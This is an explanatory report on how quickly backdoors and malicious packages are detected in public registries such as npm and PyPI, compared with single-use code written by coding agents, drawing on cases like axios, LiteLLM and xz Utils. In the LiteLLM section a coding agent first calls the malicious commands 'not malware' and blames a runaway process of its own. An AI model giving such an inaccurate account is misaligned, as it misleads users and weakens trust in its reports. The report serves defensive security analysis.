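# Does widely shared code catch backdoors faster than single-use AI-generated code?

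## What is being compared, and what counts as catching a backdoor?

A backdoor is code that someone deliberately puts into a program to give themselves or others hidden access or control. The traditional argument that open-source software, whose code anyone may read, is protected against backdoors is the many-eyes claim, which holds that flaws are found sooner when more people can look at the code. Much new code is not available to so many readers. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes and changes code over many steps with little supervision, can build a working program for a single customer, and perhaps only one person, or nobody, reads the code.

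Only half of the comparison between single-use AI-generated code and code that thousands of people share has been measured directly. Researchers have for years timed the discovery of malicious code in public software collections. Comparable timings are lacking for code with one user, so any estimate of how long backdoors last there has to come indirectly, from experiments with reviewers and AI systems.

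### A booking page and its parts

Suppose a coding agent builds a web page where a dental practice's patients can book appointments. The agent might write three hundred lines of JavaScript and use axios to send requests across the internet. Axios is a package, a unit of reusable code that other programs install, and it has 101 million downloads a week (Willison, *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, 2026). Packages come from registries, public services such as npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) and crates.io (for Rust). PyPI alone holds nearly 640,000 packages (*CHASE*, 2026). Anyone can add one, and registries often require little more than an email address and a username (*CVE Breadcrumbs*, 2025).

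A file in the booking page's folder lists its dependencies, the packages it needs to run or be built. When the practice's server builds the page, a program called a package manager installs the packages on that list, then the packages those depend on, and so on. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020), a study of malicious packages from real attacks, reports that this can bring in hundreds of packages over the life of a project. Nobody at the practice will have heard of most of them. Some include install scripts, small programs that run during installation, before anyone has opened the page.

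Updates arrive by the same route. The list usually names a range of acceptable versions ("1.14.0 or anything later in the 1 series"), and a fresh install takes the newest one in the range. Both repairs and attacks can therefore reach users without any effort on their part. In March 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of axios, and the security firm Huntress saw the first infections 89 seconds later, VentureBeat (2026) reported. A lockfile slows this down by recording the exact versions from an earlier install, which later installs reuse until somebody updates the file. In August 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of arrayref, a popular Rust package. Its 2,285 downloads were under 10% of the package's traffic because most users had older versions in their lockfiles, according to RustSec (2026), the Rust security advisory database. Both cases are supply-chain attacks,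 which reach victims through software they install or build with.

So the finished booking page has two layers. The top layer is the three hundred lines of single-use code, generated for one user or organisation and run by nobody else. Everything underneath is shared. The comparison is more between two layers of the same program than between two kinds of program, and an agent that writes the top layer does not remove the risks in the bottom one.

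The two layers differ in who examines them and in what happens when someone finds a problem. A shared package is released publicly in many versions, strangers install it, security companies scan it, and the registry can withdraw a bad release. Crates.io also publishes an advisory every time it removes a package for malware, under the policy in the Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2026). The agent generates the three hundred lines, the practice's owner may read them once, and then they run. Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by prompting an AI with little regard for the code, wrote in a comment reproduced in Willison (2025) that he rarely goes all the way with it and more often still looks at the code. But he is an expert, and a dentist may not look. If the owner did find something malicious, there would be no release for a registry to withdraw, and no advisory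 would follow.

### Malice and accident

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and it is usually accidental. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (Lohn, 2018) describes one in glibc, a library of basic functions used by many devices, that existed from November 2008 until researchers discovered it in February 2016. The paper contrasts this with the operating system of Juniper's firewalls, where someone had inserted a fixed password that opened the device and a subtle change to the encryption that helped an eavesdropper decode traffic.

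A backdoor and an accidental vulnerability can look the same in code. Ohm and colleagues say the main differences are the developer's intention and the tricks some attackers use to avoid detection. Because attackers may hide their backdoors, figures on how long ordinary bugs survive are a poor substitute for figures on backdoors. Attackers can also use a vulnerability to insert malicious code. In December 2024, an attacker exploited one in the automated build process of ultralytics, a genuine Python package for image recognition, to add code that mined cryptocurrency.

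An attacker can get malicious code into a registry by hijacking a package people already use or by planting a new one. Axios was hijacked. The attacker published a malicious version that left axios's own code unchanged but added one dependency, whose install script fetched a program for remotely controlling the victim's computer, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). A planted package is malicious from its first release. For example, faster_log appeared on crates.io in May 2025 as a working copy of a real logging package, with added code that searched log files for the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets. It had 7,181 downloads by the time a researcher reported it in September, according to Pearce (2025), in *crates.io*. The arrayref attacker used both methods, planting a package called proc-macro1 and then making the hijacked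 arrayref depend on it.

Studies of registries count malicious packages of every kind, and few of these are backdoors in the narrow sense. Among the 174 packages that Ohm and colleagues examined, 5% opened a remote command line for the attacker. More than half were built to steal data, which may include passwords and access tokens, and about a third to download another program. Code that steals data as soon as it is installed is easier to notice than a backdoor that waits, so detection speeds for malicious packages in general may well make a patient backdoor seem more likely to be caught than it is.

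### Two clocks

"How fast was it caught?" has at least two answers. Detection time runs from the publication of malicious code to the first public report of it. The exposure window runs from publication to removal from the registry. An invented case shows the gap:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | An attacker publishes a malicious version |
| Monday, 15:00 | A user posts a public warning |
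| Wednesday, 09:00 | The registry removes the version |
| Friday, 09:00 | The last affected company deletes its installed copy |

Detection time here is 6 hours, and the exposure window is 48 hours. If one study reported the detection time for npm and another reported the exposure window for PyPI, a careless reader would conclude that npm is eight times as fast, even though events followed the same timeline in both cases. The registry can also delete a package before the backdoor is publicly disclosed, because researchers often report it to the registry privately.

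In real cases, the time taken to catch a backdoor depends on whether detection or removal counts as the catch, and sources can disagree about when these happened. By the axios maintainer's own timeline, reproduced in Solar Designer's *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), the bad version went up at 00:21, outsiders first detected it around 01:00, and npm removed it at 03:15. Detection therefore took about 39 minutes and removal nearly three hours. Datadog Security Labs put the first public complaint on the project's page at 02:19 and the removal at about 03:40. In the arrayref attack, according to Socket's *Popular Rust Crates Compromised in Build-Time Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the Rust team received a report about proc-macro1 at 07:15, and a commercial scanner, which automatically checks packages for signs of malice, flagged the same package at 07:29:50. Goregaokar's *Supply chain attack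 on arrayref* (2026) records that the bad arrayref version was published at 07:15 and stayed up for 86 minutes.

The two best-known kinds of study measure different intervals. Ohm and colleagues measured the time from upload to public disclosure and found a mean of 209 days. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, measured the time online until removal and found a median of 3.1 hours. A few very slow cases can raise a mean much more than a median. The packages also differed. Ohm's were mostly planted ones with lookalike names from 2015 to 2019, while Santos-Grueiro's were all hijacked, the latest in 2026. The roughly 1,600-fold difference between the two figures may therefore have very little to do with defenders getting faster.

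Malicious code can remain available after both clocks have stopped, because mirrors, servers that hold copies of a registry's packages, may keep what the registry has deleted. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) studied malicious modules for the Go language that had already disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub. They found that at least 99.4% were still available through Go's proxy, the server from which Go programs normally fetch modules.

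### The backdoors nobody has found

Every published detection time comes from a backdoor that somebody detected, so averages of those times leave out the backdoors that are still hidden. For example, attackers might slip ten backdoors into ten packages on the same day. Defenders might find six of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12 days, while the other four are still in place two years later. A researcher who collects the known cases would report a mean of 4 days. The mean for all ten would be at least 294 days, since each hidden backdoor has already lasted 730. The median is less distorted, at 2.5 days for the six and 8.5 for the ten, but only because the hidden backdoors are a minority. If six of the ten had stayed hidden, the true median would be more than two years.

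Medical statisticians face a milder version of this problem. Some patients outlive the study, but the researchers know how many there are and how long each has lived so far, and standard methods can use that information. Researchers have no such record of a hidden backdoor, because only the attacker knows it exists. Lohn makes the same point about unknown flaws generally.

The gap also distorts trends. A collection that closes in December can include a backdoor from November only if someone found it within weeks, so the most recent cases seem to have been caught quickly, whatever the true speed of detection. Some studies' rules also exclude undetected cases outright. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, assembled 23,425 malicious packages and, to weed out false alarms, treated a package as harmless if its registry had not removed it. This was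 a sensible precaution, but it kept out any malicious package the registry had missed. They observe that sophisticated attacks "have yet to emerge or be detected", which leaves open whether such attacks do not yet exist or have gone unnoticed.

Zhou and colleagues also found that 80% of malicious packages appeared in the reports of only one source. When two independent searches of a pond turn up few of the same fish, ecologists infer that many fish remain. The same reasoning suggests, though less strongly, that many malicious packages remain undetected. The inference is weaker here because a registry that acts on the first report removes the package before another source can find it.

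Other omissions probably make detection look slower than it is. Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages but could recover the code of only 174, mostly from mirrors and archives, and their timings cover only those 174. A package that the registry deletes within minutes may never reach a mirror, so the quickest catches are probably missing. The published averages for shared code could therefore be too long or too short, though only the backdoors still hidden could throw them off by years. Hardly any comparable collection exists for single-use code. An owner who finds a backdoor has no customary place to report it, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that the code is clean.

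### Many readers, many runners

People who speak of "many eyes" tend to conflate the many people who may read a popular package's code with the many who may run it. Lohn lists four ways a hidden flaw can be found or removed: someone catches an attacker using it, testing exposes it, a developer notices it while revising the code, or a developer happens to rewrite the lines without knowing the flaw was there. The first two require someone to run the program, while the other two require someone to open the file.

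People reading axios's public code had little chance of catching the attack. The attacker published straight to npm, with no matching release on GitHub, as Willison noted, so the public code looked unchanged. The install script also deleted itself after running and left a clean file in its place. But Huntress could see infections on customers' machines as they happened. Juniper's fixed password is the reverse case, easier to catch by reading the code than by using the firewall. Lohn judges that even a casual reader would have spotted it, yet it stayed for years in proprietary code that many organisations ran and few people could read. Ordinary use of a firewall would never have involved typing that password.

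Attackers try to evade both people who read the code and people who run it. Of the packages in Ohm and colleagues' collection, 49% disguised their code in some way, which makes it harder to read, and 41% checked for some condition before doing harm, so running them might reveal nothing. One package, flatmap-stream, did both. Its malicious code was encrypted, and the key was the description of the one package it was meant to attack, so it stayed unreadable and inactive anywhere else.

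Download counts, the usual measure of popularity, are a rough guide to how much a package is run, but they reveal almost nothing about how many people read its code, and many downloads come from build servers with no person present. Scanners complicate the comparison further because they examine code that no human has opened. Still, a widely used package runs on thousands of machines with different settings, dates and monitoring tools, so a backdoor's trigger condition that stays false on one may come true on another. The dentist's three hundred lines run on one server, so only that server's owner is in a position to catch a backdoor that waits for a particular date or patient's name.

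## How quickly are malicious packages caught in public registries?

Registries usually remove malicious versions of popular packages within hours of publication. Rarely installed packages that were malicious from the start have often stayed up for weeks or months, although the main figures for them come from attacks before 2020.

### Lookalike packages, 2015 to 2019

The older figures come from Ohm and colleagues, who searched the Snyk vulnerability database, security advisories and research blogs in the summer of 2019 and updated their collection in January 2020. For each of the 174 packages, they took the upload date from Libraries.io, a service that tracks releases across registries, and the disclosure date from the advisory or incident report. The time from upload to disclosure averaged 209 days but varied widely, with a median of 67 days and a standard deviation of 258.

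The slowest detection took 1,216 days, more than three years. An attacker had taken over rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm package, and nobody reported it. The shortest detection time was minus one day, for a package whose developers had bundled a copy of eslint-scope, another package whose infection was already public. Other cases fell in between, such as jeilyfish, a Python package named one letter away from the genuine jellyfish. It fetched a script that stole login and encryption keys from Windows machines. The attacker uploaded it on 11 December 2018, and it was removed a year and a day later, two weeks after the attacker published a second package that depended on it.

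Like jeilyfish, 61% of the packages imitated the name of an existing package, typically changing a single character, so that people who mistyped it would install the wrong one. Ohm and colleagues linked 157 of the 174 packages to at least one other in the set through reused code or a dependency, and sorted these into 21 clusters. The largest cluster had 36 packages. The attacker uploaded 11 of them within 15 minutes and the other 25 within half an hour two weeks later. Someone who finds one package in a cluster can search for the rest, so the 174 durations provide much less evidence than 174 independent observations would. PyPI had the longest average duration and RubyGems tended to have shorter ones, but these comparisons rest on 28 and 37 packages, and one or two campaigns could have produced the differences.

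### Hijacked packages, 2018 to 2026

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed and timed 12 hijacks in which the attacker used a maintainer's stolen password or publishing token. Ten were on npm and two on PyPI, from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026. An incident qualified if an advisory or post-mortem named the malicious versions and attributed them to stolen credentials. Santos-Grueiro took only one or two packages from any campaign that hit many. The resulting sample has 41 malicious releases of 15 packages.

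These releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Registries removed 36 of the 41 within a day, and the longest known exposure was 2.5 days. The other five were releases of @rspack/core, hijacked in 2024, and eslint-config-prettier, hijacked in 2025. The removal time for one of the five is unknown.

The 3.1-hour median is approximate. Sources gave a precise removal time for only 17 releases. Santos-Grueiro inferred the time for three more and had only an upper bound for 20 others, meaning the release was gone by then and perhaps earlier. The true median may therefore be shorter. It also counts releases rather than attacks, and attackers often publish several bad versions in a row. The 2021 attack on coa and rc contributes nine releases, and the August 2025 attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, contributes eight, all gone within a day. Together, the two attacks make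 up 41% of the sample.

A more serious limit is that the sample includes only attacks that somebody had traced to stolen credentials and written up, which is most likely to happen when the package is famous. To include more attacks, Santos-Grueiro also took a census of every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to 27 September 2026, keeping only established packages. A package qualified if at least three versions that no advisory lists were 30 or more days older than its first malicious version, and if npm had removed at least one of its malicious versions. This left 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 packages.

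GitHub had issued an advisory within a day of publication for 76% of those versions, within a week for 83% and within 30 days for 90%. Nearly all had one within a year. The slowest tenth amounts to over 400 versions, but npm often removes a malicious release before GitHub issues the advisory, so these percentages probably make the exposure look longer than it was. The census also misses attacks that never received an advisory, including two of the 12 reconstructed incidents, @rspack/core and posthog-node.

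The census also covers few separate attacks. Santos-Grueiro groups packages into a wave when at least three were hit in succession, with no more than 72 hours between one and the next. By this count, the 1,654 packages trace back to 33 incidents, of which 17 were waves and 16 were attacks on a single package. The 76% therefore mostly measures how quickly GitHub dealt with 17 waves. The first discovery in a wave gives investigators a pattern to search for in other packages, but they have to find an isolated backdoor without that help.

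### Axios: 31 March 2026

The attack on axios started about two weeks before any malicious code appeared. According to the maintainer's post-mortem, which Solar Designer reproduced, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace. They then arranged a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he thought was the missing item, and it gave the attackers control of his computer and, through it, his npm account.

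At 05:57 UTC on 30 March, the attackers published a first version of plain-crypto-js, the package that later carried the malicious install script. Datadog Security Labs thinks this version was probably a harmless copy of a real encryption library. The malicious version followed at 23:59, and the axios release that depended on it was published at 00:21 on 31 March. Infections began within two minutes of that release. The security company Sophos reported in *axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* that it first saw related activity on its customers' machines at about 00:45 and widespread impact by 01:00. Around that time, the attackers published a second malicious version of axios for users of an older release line.

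Several people raised the alarm. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* credits Joe Desimone of the software company Elastic with raising it publicly, in a post on X that read, "Need someone from npmjs security team to dm me NOW". Meanwhile, DigitalBrainJS, a volunteer who helps maintain axios, had opened a request at 01:38 to mark the bad versions as deprecated and had contacted npm directly. DigitalBrainJS could not lock the attackers out because the account they had stolen had higher permissions. The attackers used that account to delete warnings that Ashish Kurmi of the security firm StepSecurity posted on the project's GitHub page at 02:19 and 02:32, but his third warning, posted at 03:00, stayed up.

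According to the maintainer's timeline, outsiders detected the attack less than a quarter of the way through the exposure window. Reaching someone at npm who could act and getting the two versions removed took another two and a quarter hours.

Huntress saw at least 135 of its customers' machines contact the attackers' server during the window. The security company eSentire identified 19 affected customers, mostly software firms, in *Examining the blast radius from the axios npm supply chain compromise*. Both counts cover only the security companies' customers, so the total must be higher. Axios usually has 101 million downloads a week, which would mean about 1.7 million in those three hours, but many of those downloads will have been of an older, clean version pinned by a lockfile.

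### LiteLLM: 24 March 2026

A week earlier, attackers had published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call many AI models in the same way. They had obtained a publishing token through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. The malware collected passwords, keys and other credentials and sent them to a remote server.

One of the engineers it reached was Callum McMahon at FutureSearch, whom the security advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) credits as the reporter. His own log, in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, gives the sequence in UTC:

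| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | The attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | A plugin in McMahon's code editor installs it as a dependency |
| 11:09 | He forces a restart after about 11,000 processes overwhelm his laptop |
| 11:13 | He starts investigating with Claude Code, a coding agent |
| 11:40 | They find the malicious file |
| 11:58 | He confirms that PyPI is still serving it and emails PyPI |
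| 12:02 | He publishes a warning |

McMahon had not asked for LiteLLM and was not reading its code. He noticed the attack because the attackers had made a mistake. Their file ran whenever Python started, and it began by starting Python again, so the copies multiplied until the machine stopped working. Claude Code at first told him that the suspicious commands were "not malware" and attributed them to a runaway process of its own. McMahon kept asking, and according to FutureSearch, it took some healthy scepticism on his part to get the agent to look for malice.

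PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) measures 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes from the report to quarantine, which blocks further installation. If McMahon's email was the first report, an earlier malicious version, 1.82.7, would have been uploaded at about 10:39 and quarantine would have begun at about 13:11. People downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times in that interval, but PyPI doesn't report how many machines were infected. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version rather than a fixed one.

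PyPI received 13 reports, but McMahon's warning was on Reddit by 12:04, so it is hard to say how many people found the malware independently. A less clumsy payload might have lasted longer. The same stolen-credential campaign also compromised telnyx, a package for a phone and messaging service. The first report of that attack came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and quarantine took another 1 hour 57 minutes, even though PyPI's system imposed it automatically once trusted reporters had flagged the package.

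### The August 2026 worm

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. In a registry, it can steal a developer's publishing credentials and use them to release infected versions of that developer's other packages. It then does the same to developers who install those versions. A worm called Shai-Hulud first spread through npm this way in September 2025. In May 2026, people claiming to belong to a group called TeamPCP released the worm's source code, and imitators followed.

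The outbreak of early August 2026 began with a compromised GitHub account belonging to the maintainer of Keyv and Cacheable, two widely used libraries for storing temporary data. On 4 August, Underhill (2026) reported hundreds of affected packages in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. A day later, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cited a fuller count from Aikido, the security company that reported the variant and named it ChainDrop. Aikido had found at least 868 infected packages across 1,381 versions, so the 1,300 in the headline refers to versions rather than packages.

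The infected packages normally have a combined 2 billion downloads a month. That indicates how far the worm could have spread, but TechRadar doesn't say how many machines it reached. TechRadar also doesn't give publication and removal times, so we can't compare how quickly this outbreak was caught with axios or LiteLLM. Any worm would be hard to time, because each new infected version has to be timed separately, and a version that appears on the second day, when every scanner is already looking for the same code, should be much easier to catch than the first. If all 1,381 versions met the criteria of Santos-Grueiro's census, this one outbreak would account for about a third of the census.

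### From 209 days to 3.1 hours

The gap between the two headline figures reflects differences in what each study timed as well as any progress by defenders:

| Source | What was timed | Start and end of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm and colleagues | 174 packages from 2015–2019, mostly lookalikes | Upload to public report | Mean 209 days, median 67 days |
| Santos-Grueiro, incidents | 41 releases of hijacked packages, 2018–2026 | Publication to removal | Median 3.1 hours |
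| Santos-Grueiro, census | 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages, 2023–2026 | Publication to advisory | 76% within a day, 90% within 30 days |
| PyPI | Over 2,000 malware reports in 2025 | Report to handling | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours |

Comparing median with median shrinks the gap from about 1,600-fold to about 520-fold. Some of the remaining gap may come from how Ohm and colleagues dated discovery. They relied on advisories and incident reports, and databases of malicious packages can lag far behind the first warning. *IntelliRadar* (2024), which gathers such warnings from many sources, had 6,340 malicious npm packages on record more than 100 days before they appeared in Snyk's database. Dating discovery by Snyk's entry would add months to each of those cases. A lag of that size could account for a good part of a 67-day median, but it does not show that the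 209 days are wrong, since Ohm and colleagues also used sources other than Snyk and studied earlier years.

The kind of package matters more than any increase in defenders' speed. Old hijacks did not last much longer than recent ones, as they should have if defenders had become hundreds of times faster. The 13 oldest releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample, from the 2018 attack on eslint-scope and the 2021 attacks on ua-parser-js, coa and rc, were all removed within a day. The five that may have lasted longer than a day are from 2024 and 2025. JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* (2023), a security company's review of well-known cases, likewise reports that the ua-parser-js and coa hijacks were detected after a few hours.

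Some of JFrog's cases took longer to detect. A malicious dependency of PyTorch, the machine-learning library, went undetected for five days over Christmas 2022. Earlier that year, the developer of colors and faker sabotaged his own packages with an endless loop, which took two days to discover. The developer of node-ipc added code that overwrote files only on computers with Russian or Belarusian IP addresses, which took eight days to discover. JFrog's cases are few and were chosen because they were notorious, and sabotage by a developer differs from theft of an account. Still, they suggest that malicious code in popular packages was caught within hours to days several years ago, about as quickly as it is now.

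The effect of popularity is hard to separate from the effect of attack type here, because attackers hijack packages that people already use, whereas a newly planted lookalike starts with no users. Use may matter more than attack type. In the slowest catch in Ohm and colleagues' collection, rpc-websocket, the attacker had taken over an existing package that was abandoned, though one case isn't enough to be sure.

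Registries seem to have become faster at acting on reports. In PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), most responses took less than about eight hours, excluding seven that took more than two weeks. According to PyPI (2025), the registry handled two thirds of reports within four hours, and the slowest took four days. This gain is useful, because the wait between warning and removal was a large part of the exposure in the axios and LiteLLM attacks. But it saves only hours, while the two headline figures differ by months. These response times are also measured from when someone files a report, so they leave out packages that nobody suspects.

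A new measurement of planted packages would show whether detection is getting faster or slower, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the one by Ohm and colleagues. This is a large gap because PyPI says most of the malware it receives arrives as new packages, among the 700 to 800 projects created there each day. Recent evidence on new packages is scattered and mixed. *IntelliRadar* recorded about 4,500 malicious npm packages and 549 on PyPI on the day of their release. However, faster_log lasted about four months on crates.io in 2025, and *CHASE* mentions a PyPI package that lasted longer than any in the 2020 collection. It stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

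Dedicated searches also keep finding malicious packages that others had missed. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes PyGuard, a detection tool that found 219 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI, all of which the registry confirmed and removed. They had been downloaded 39,420 times in three months, an average of about 180 each, though some of those downloads would have come from mirrors and scanners. Nearly 95% of the packages attacked during installation, when an attack is easiest to notice, so these were not especially subtle backdoors that only an expert could have recognised.

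The recent study most similar to Ohm and colleagues' is by Bae and Yagemann, who tracked a single campaign in the Go language. The attackers copied genuine projects, added code that downloaded and ran another program, and republished them under their own accounts, using fake endorsements to make some look popular. A public warning on Reddit prompted the researchers to start searching in March 2025. They identified 2,289 malicious versions that had first appeared between March and mid-July. In August, 703 of these (31%) still had live GitHub pages, which had been up for between a couple of weeks and five months. GitHub removed 684 malicious repositories after the researchers reported them.

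Bae and Yagemann wanted to measure what survives a takedown, so they don't give a detection time for each copy, which would be hard to define in a campaign like this. The attack was caught early if detection means the first warning on Reddit, which came before many of the copies existed. But hundreds of copies went unreported for weeks or months after that warning, because nobody had connected them to it.

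## Which backdoors in shared code go unnoticed for months or years?

The backdoors that last longest are usually in packages that few people install, or do nothing that a user would notice. Most of the backdoors that took a long time to find were in obscure npm packages. Hijacked releases of popular packages stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and most of them did something users would notice. The best-known attempt to hide a backdoor in software that almost everyone uses took over two years to prepare, and an engineer exposed it about a month after its release.

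### xz Utils, 2021 to 2024

xz Utils is a set of programs for compressing data, and nearly every Linux system includes it. It depended on Lasse Collin, who maintained it as an unpaid hobby, according to Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list the first of many fixes, as CyberScoop recounts. In the spring of 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began to criticise Collin for neglecting the project. Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer" and asked why Tan couldn't add code directly. Techdirt describes these critics as sockpuppets, false identities that the attackers had created to put pressure on Collin.

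Tan was a diligent and effective contributor for more than two years, according to programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without anyone's approval.

The backdoor appeared in xz 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and again in 5.6.1 on 9 March, according to *Security Alert* (2024). It targeted SSH, the standard way for administrators to log in to a remote computer. The most common SSH server program doesn't use xz directly, but Debian and several other versions of Linux modify it in a way that loads xz's compression library. Once loaded, the backdoor checked for hidden commands from the attacker at the start of a login.

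The attackers had split the backdoor into parts that looked harmless separately. Most of it was in two files disguised as test data. The line that activated them was in the release archives, which Linux distributions use to build their own copies, but not in the public code on GitHub. Someone could have read every line of program code there without finding the backdoor. It also stayed inactive under some of the tools programmers use to investigate faults.

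Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor because logins were slow. His message to a security mailing list on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), described odd symptoms he had noticed over several weeks on machines running Debian's development version. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to the backdoor, which was searching the computer's memory for a function to replace. He wrote that he was not a security researcher, and he had at first suspected that someone had tampered only with Debian's copy.

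The backdoor had also caused crashes and set off errors in a memory-checking tool. Whoever used Tan's account made changes in 5.6.1 to remove these symptoms and discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. So other people had probably seen signs of the backdoor before Freund did and accepted an innocent explanation.

The backdoor was detected in only about a month, despite the long preparation. By then, few distributions had adopted the two versions, and most of those were pre-release. People who try out unfinished versions of Linux protected everyone else, which may be evidence that the testing system worked. But the attackers could have corrected the mistake that caused the half-second delay, as they had already tried to correct the crashes. Nobody knows how long a faster version would have gone unnoticed, and it could easily have reached the stable releases that most servers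 run.

Techdirt argues that AI models could cut attackers' preparation from years to months or weeks by writing useful patches and running many false identities at once. It gives no example of such an attack. Faster preparation would let attackers try more often, but it wouldn't by itself make the backdoors harder to find.

### Little-used packages on npm

Few attackers go to so much trouble, and they may not need to in an obscure package. *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (Ahmed, 2026), published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that the security company CloudSEK uncovered. It appears to be the work of one person, who had published 12 packages since August 2023. Eight of them were malicious, according to *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026). These eight packages installed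 programs that stole data from Windows computers or controlled them remotely.

The eight packages had only 40,767 downloads in total over three years. Function-flag accounts for 37,419 of them, and the other seven packages averaged fewer than 480 each. Function-flag first appeared in July 2024, so it averaged about 1,400 downloads a month, as many as axios gets in about eight seconds.

By the time of Ahmed's report, function-flag had been public for more than two years, but its true detection time may be shorter for two reasons. First, attackers sometimes publish a harmless version before a malicious one, although The Hacker News reports that each version of function-flag fetched a malicious program from a different location. Even the latest version dated from 4 August 2025, almost 14 months before Ahmed's report. Second, someone may have published a warning about an individual package before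 CloudSEK connected them all. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that gaps in the advisories left some of the threats uncovered, which suggests that advisories covered others.

The packages downloaded much of their harmful code after they were installed. One, function-color, contained no malicious program itself but listed function-flag as a dependency. The attack worked only on Windows, so a developer who installed a package on a Linux server would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Later in October, The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) described another package linked to the campaign. Its malicious code was in a compiled Windows file, which is much harder to read than JavaScript.

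Coinbase-wallet-utils, a package from a different campaign, had almost no disguise. Its two files totaled 753 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. It was described as a tool for connecting programs to Coinbase wallets, which hold cryptocurrency, but its code only collected information about the computer and sent it to the attacker. Anyone who opened the files could have seen that they had nothing to do with wallets.

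The attacker published coinbase-wallet-utils on 9 May 2026, together with ethers-jss, a package that stole the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Cyfirma's *New NPM Supply Chain Campaign Identified* (2026) reported both on 11 June, 33 days later. By then the packages had 185 and 311 downloads, and each was still gaining more than 60 a week.

### indexed-btree, June to September 2026

The malicious npm package indexed-btree imitated sorted-btree, a genuine package for keeping data in order. A user uploaded it on 18 June 2026. By 22 September, when The Hacker News published *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026), it had millions of downloads and was no longer available from npm. It was therefore detected within 96 days.

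Many malicious npm packages, including the hijacked version of axios, rely on install scripts. Version 12 of npm stopped running these scripts automatically, and The Hacker News suggests that attackers are adapting. The malicious code in indexed-btree ran only when a program used the package to store something, so a scanner that watched only the installation would have missed it. After running, the code deleted its own files and removed the trigger from the package's code, so someone who investigated an infected machine later might have found nothing suspicious in the package.

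The security company Checkmarx linked ten other packages to the same operation, and npm has removed those too. The attackers may have made 109 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth about €231,000. The attack may have lasted for three months, in a package that appears from its download count to have been popular.

### How long might a backdoor that looks like a bug last?

Close examination left little doubt that these backdoors were deliberate. A more careful attacker might write one that looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a missing check on who may view a record. Nobody has a collection of such backdoors to study, so the closest available guide is how long accidental vulnerabilities go unnoticed.

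In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 1.5 million npm packages from a September 2023 snapshot. About 1.08 million remained after they discarded packages that were no longer available or that npm had marked as deprecated or malicious. They mapped each package's dependencies, searched two public databases for known vulnerabilities, and found about 1,500. For each vulnerability, they measured the time from the first vulnerable release to the earliest public advisory.

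The median vulnerability went undisclosed for about 71 months, or almost six years. Severity made little difference, with the most critical vulnerabilities taking about four months longer than the rest. If a backdoor published in December 2026 followed the same pattern, it would have an even chance of still being undisclosed in November 2032.

However, someone often knew about the flaw before the advisory. The median time to a fix was 59 months, and for 83.1% of the vulnerabilities, a fixed version came out before the advisory. Maintainers often keep quiet about a flaw until they have fixed it, so that attackers can't exploit it in the meantime. Sometimes they release a fix without ever describing it as a security fix. The median interval between fix and advisory was only 19 days. The median times to a fix and to an advisory are a year apart, but subtracting one median from the other doesn't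 generally give the median interval between the two events.

Both medians could be too long or too short. Robinson and colleagues used the medical statisticians' methods to allow for known vulnerabilities that still have no fix, but undiscovered ones are missing and would make the medians longer. An advisory may also list every earlier version of a package as affected because nobody has checked when the flaw first appeared, which would make some vulnerabilities look older than they are.

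Even an accurate figure for how long accidental vulnerabilities go unnoticed might not apply to backdoors. Nobody knows about an accidental vulnerability at first, so nobody exploits it, whereas the person who plants a backdoor knows about it from the first day and presumably intends to use it. That use may leave traces, such as unexplained network traffic or missing money, which would tend to help people find the backdoor sooner. The effect would be weaker if the attacker used the backdoor only once a year against a single target.

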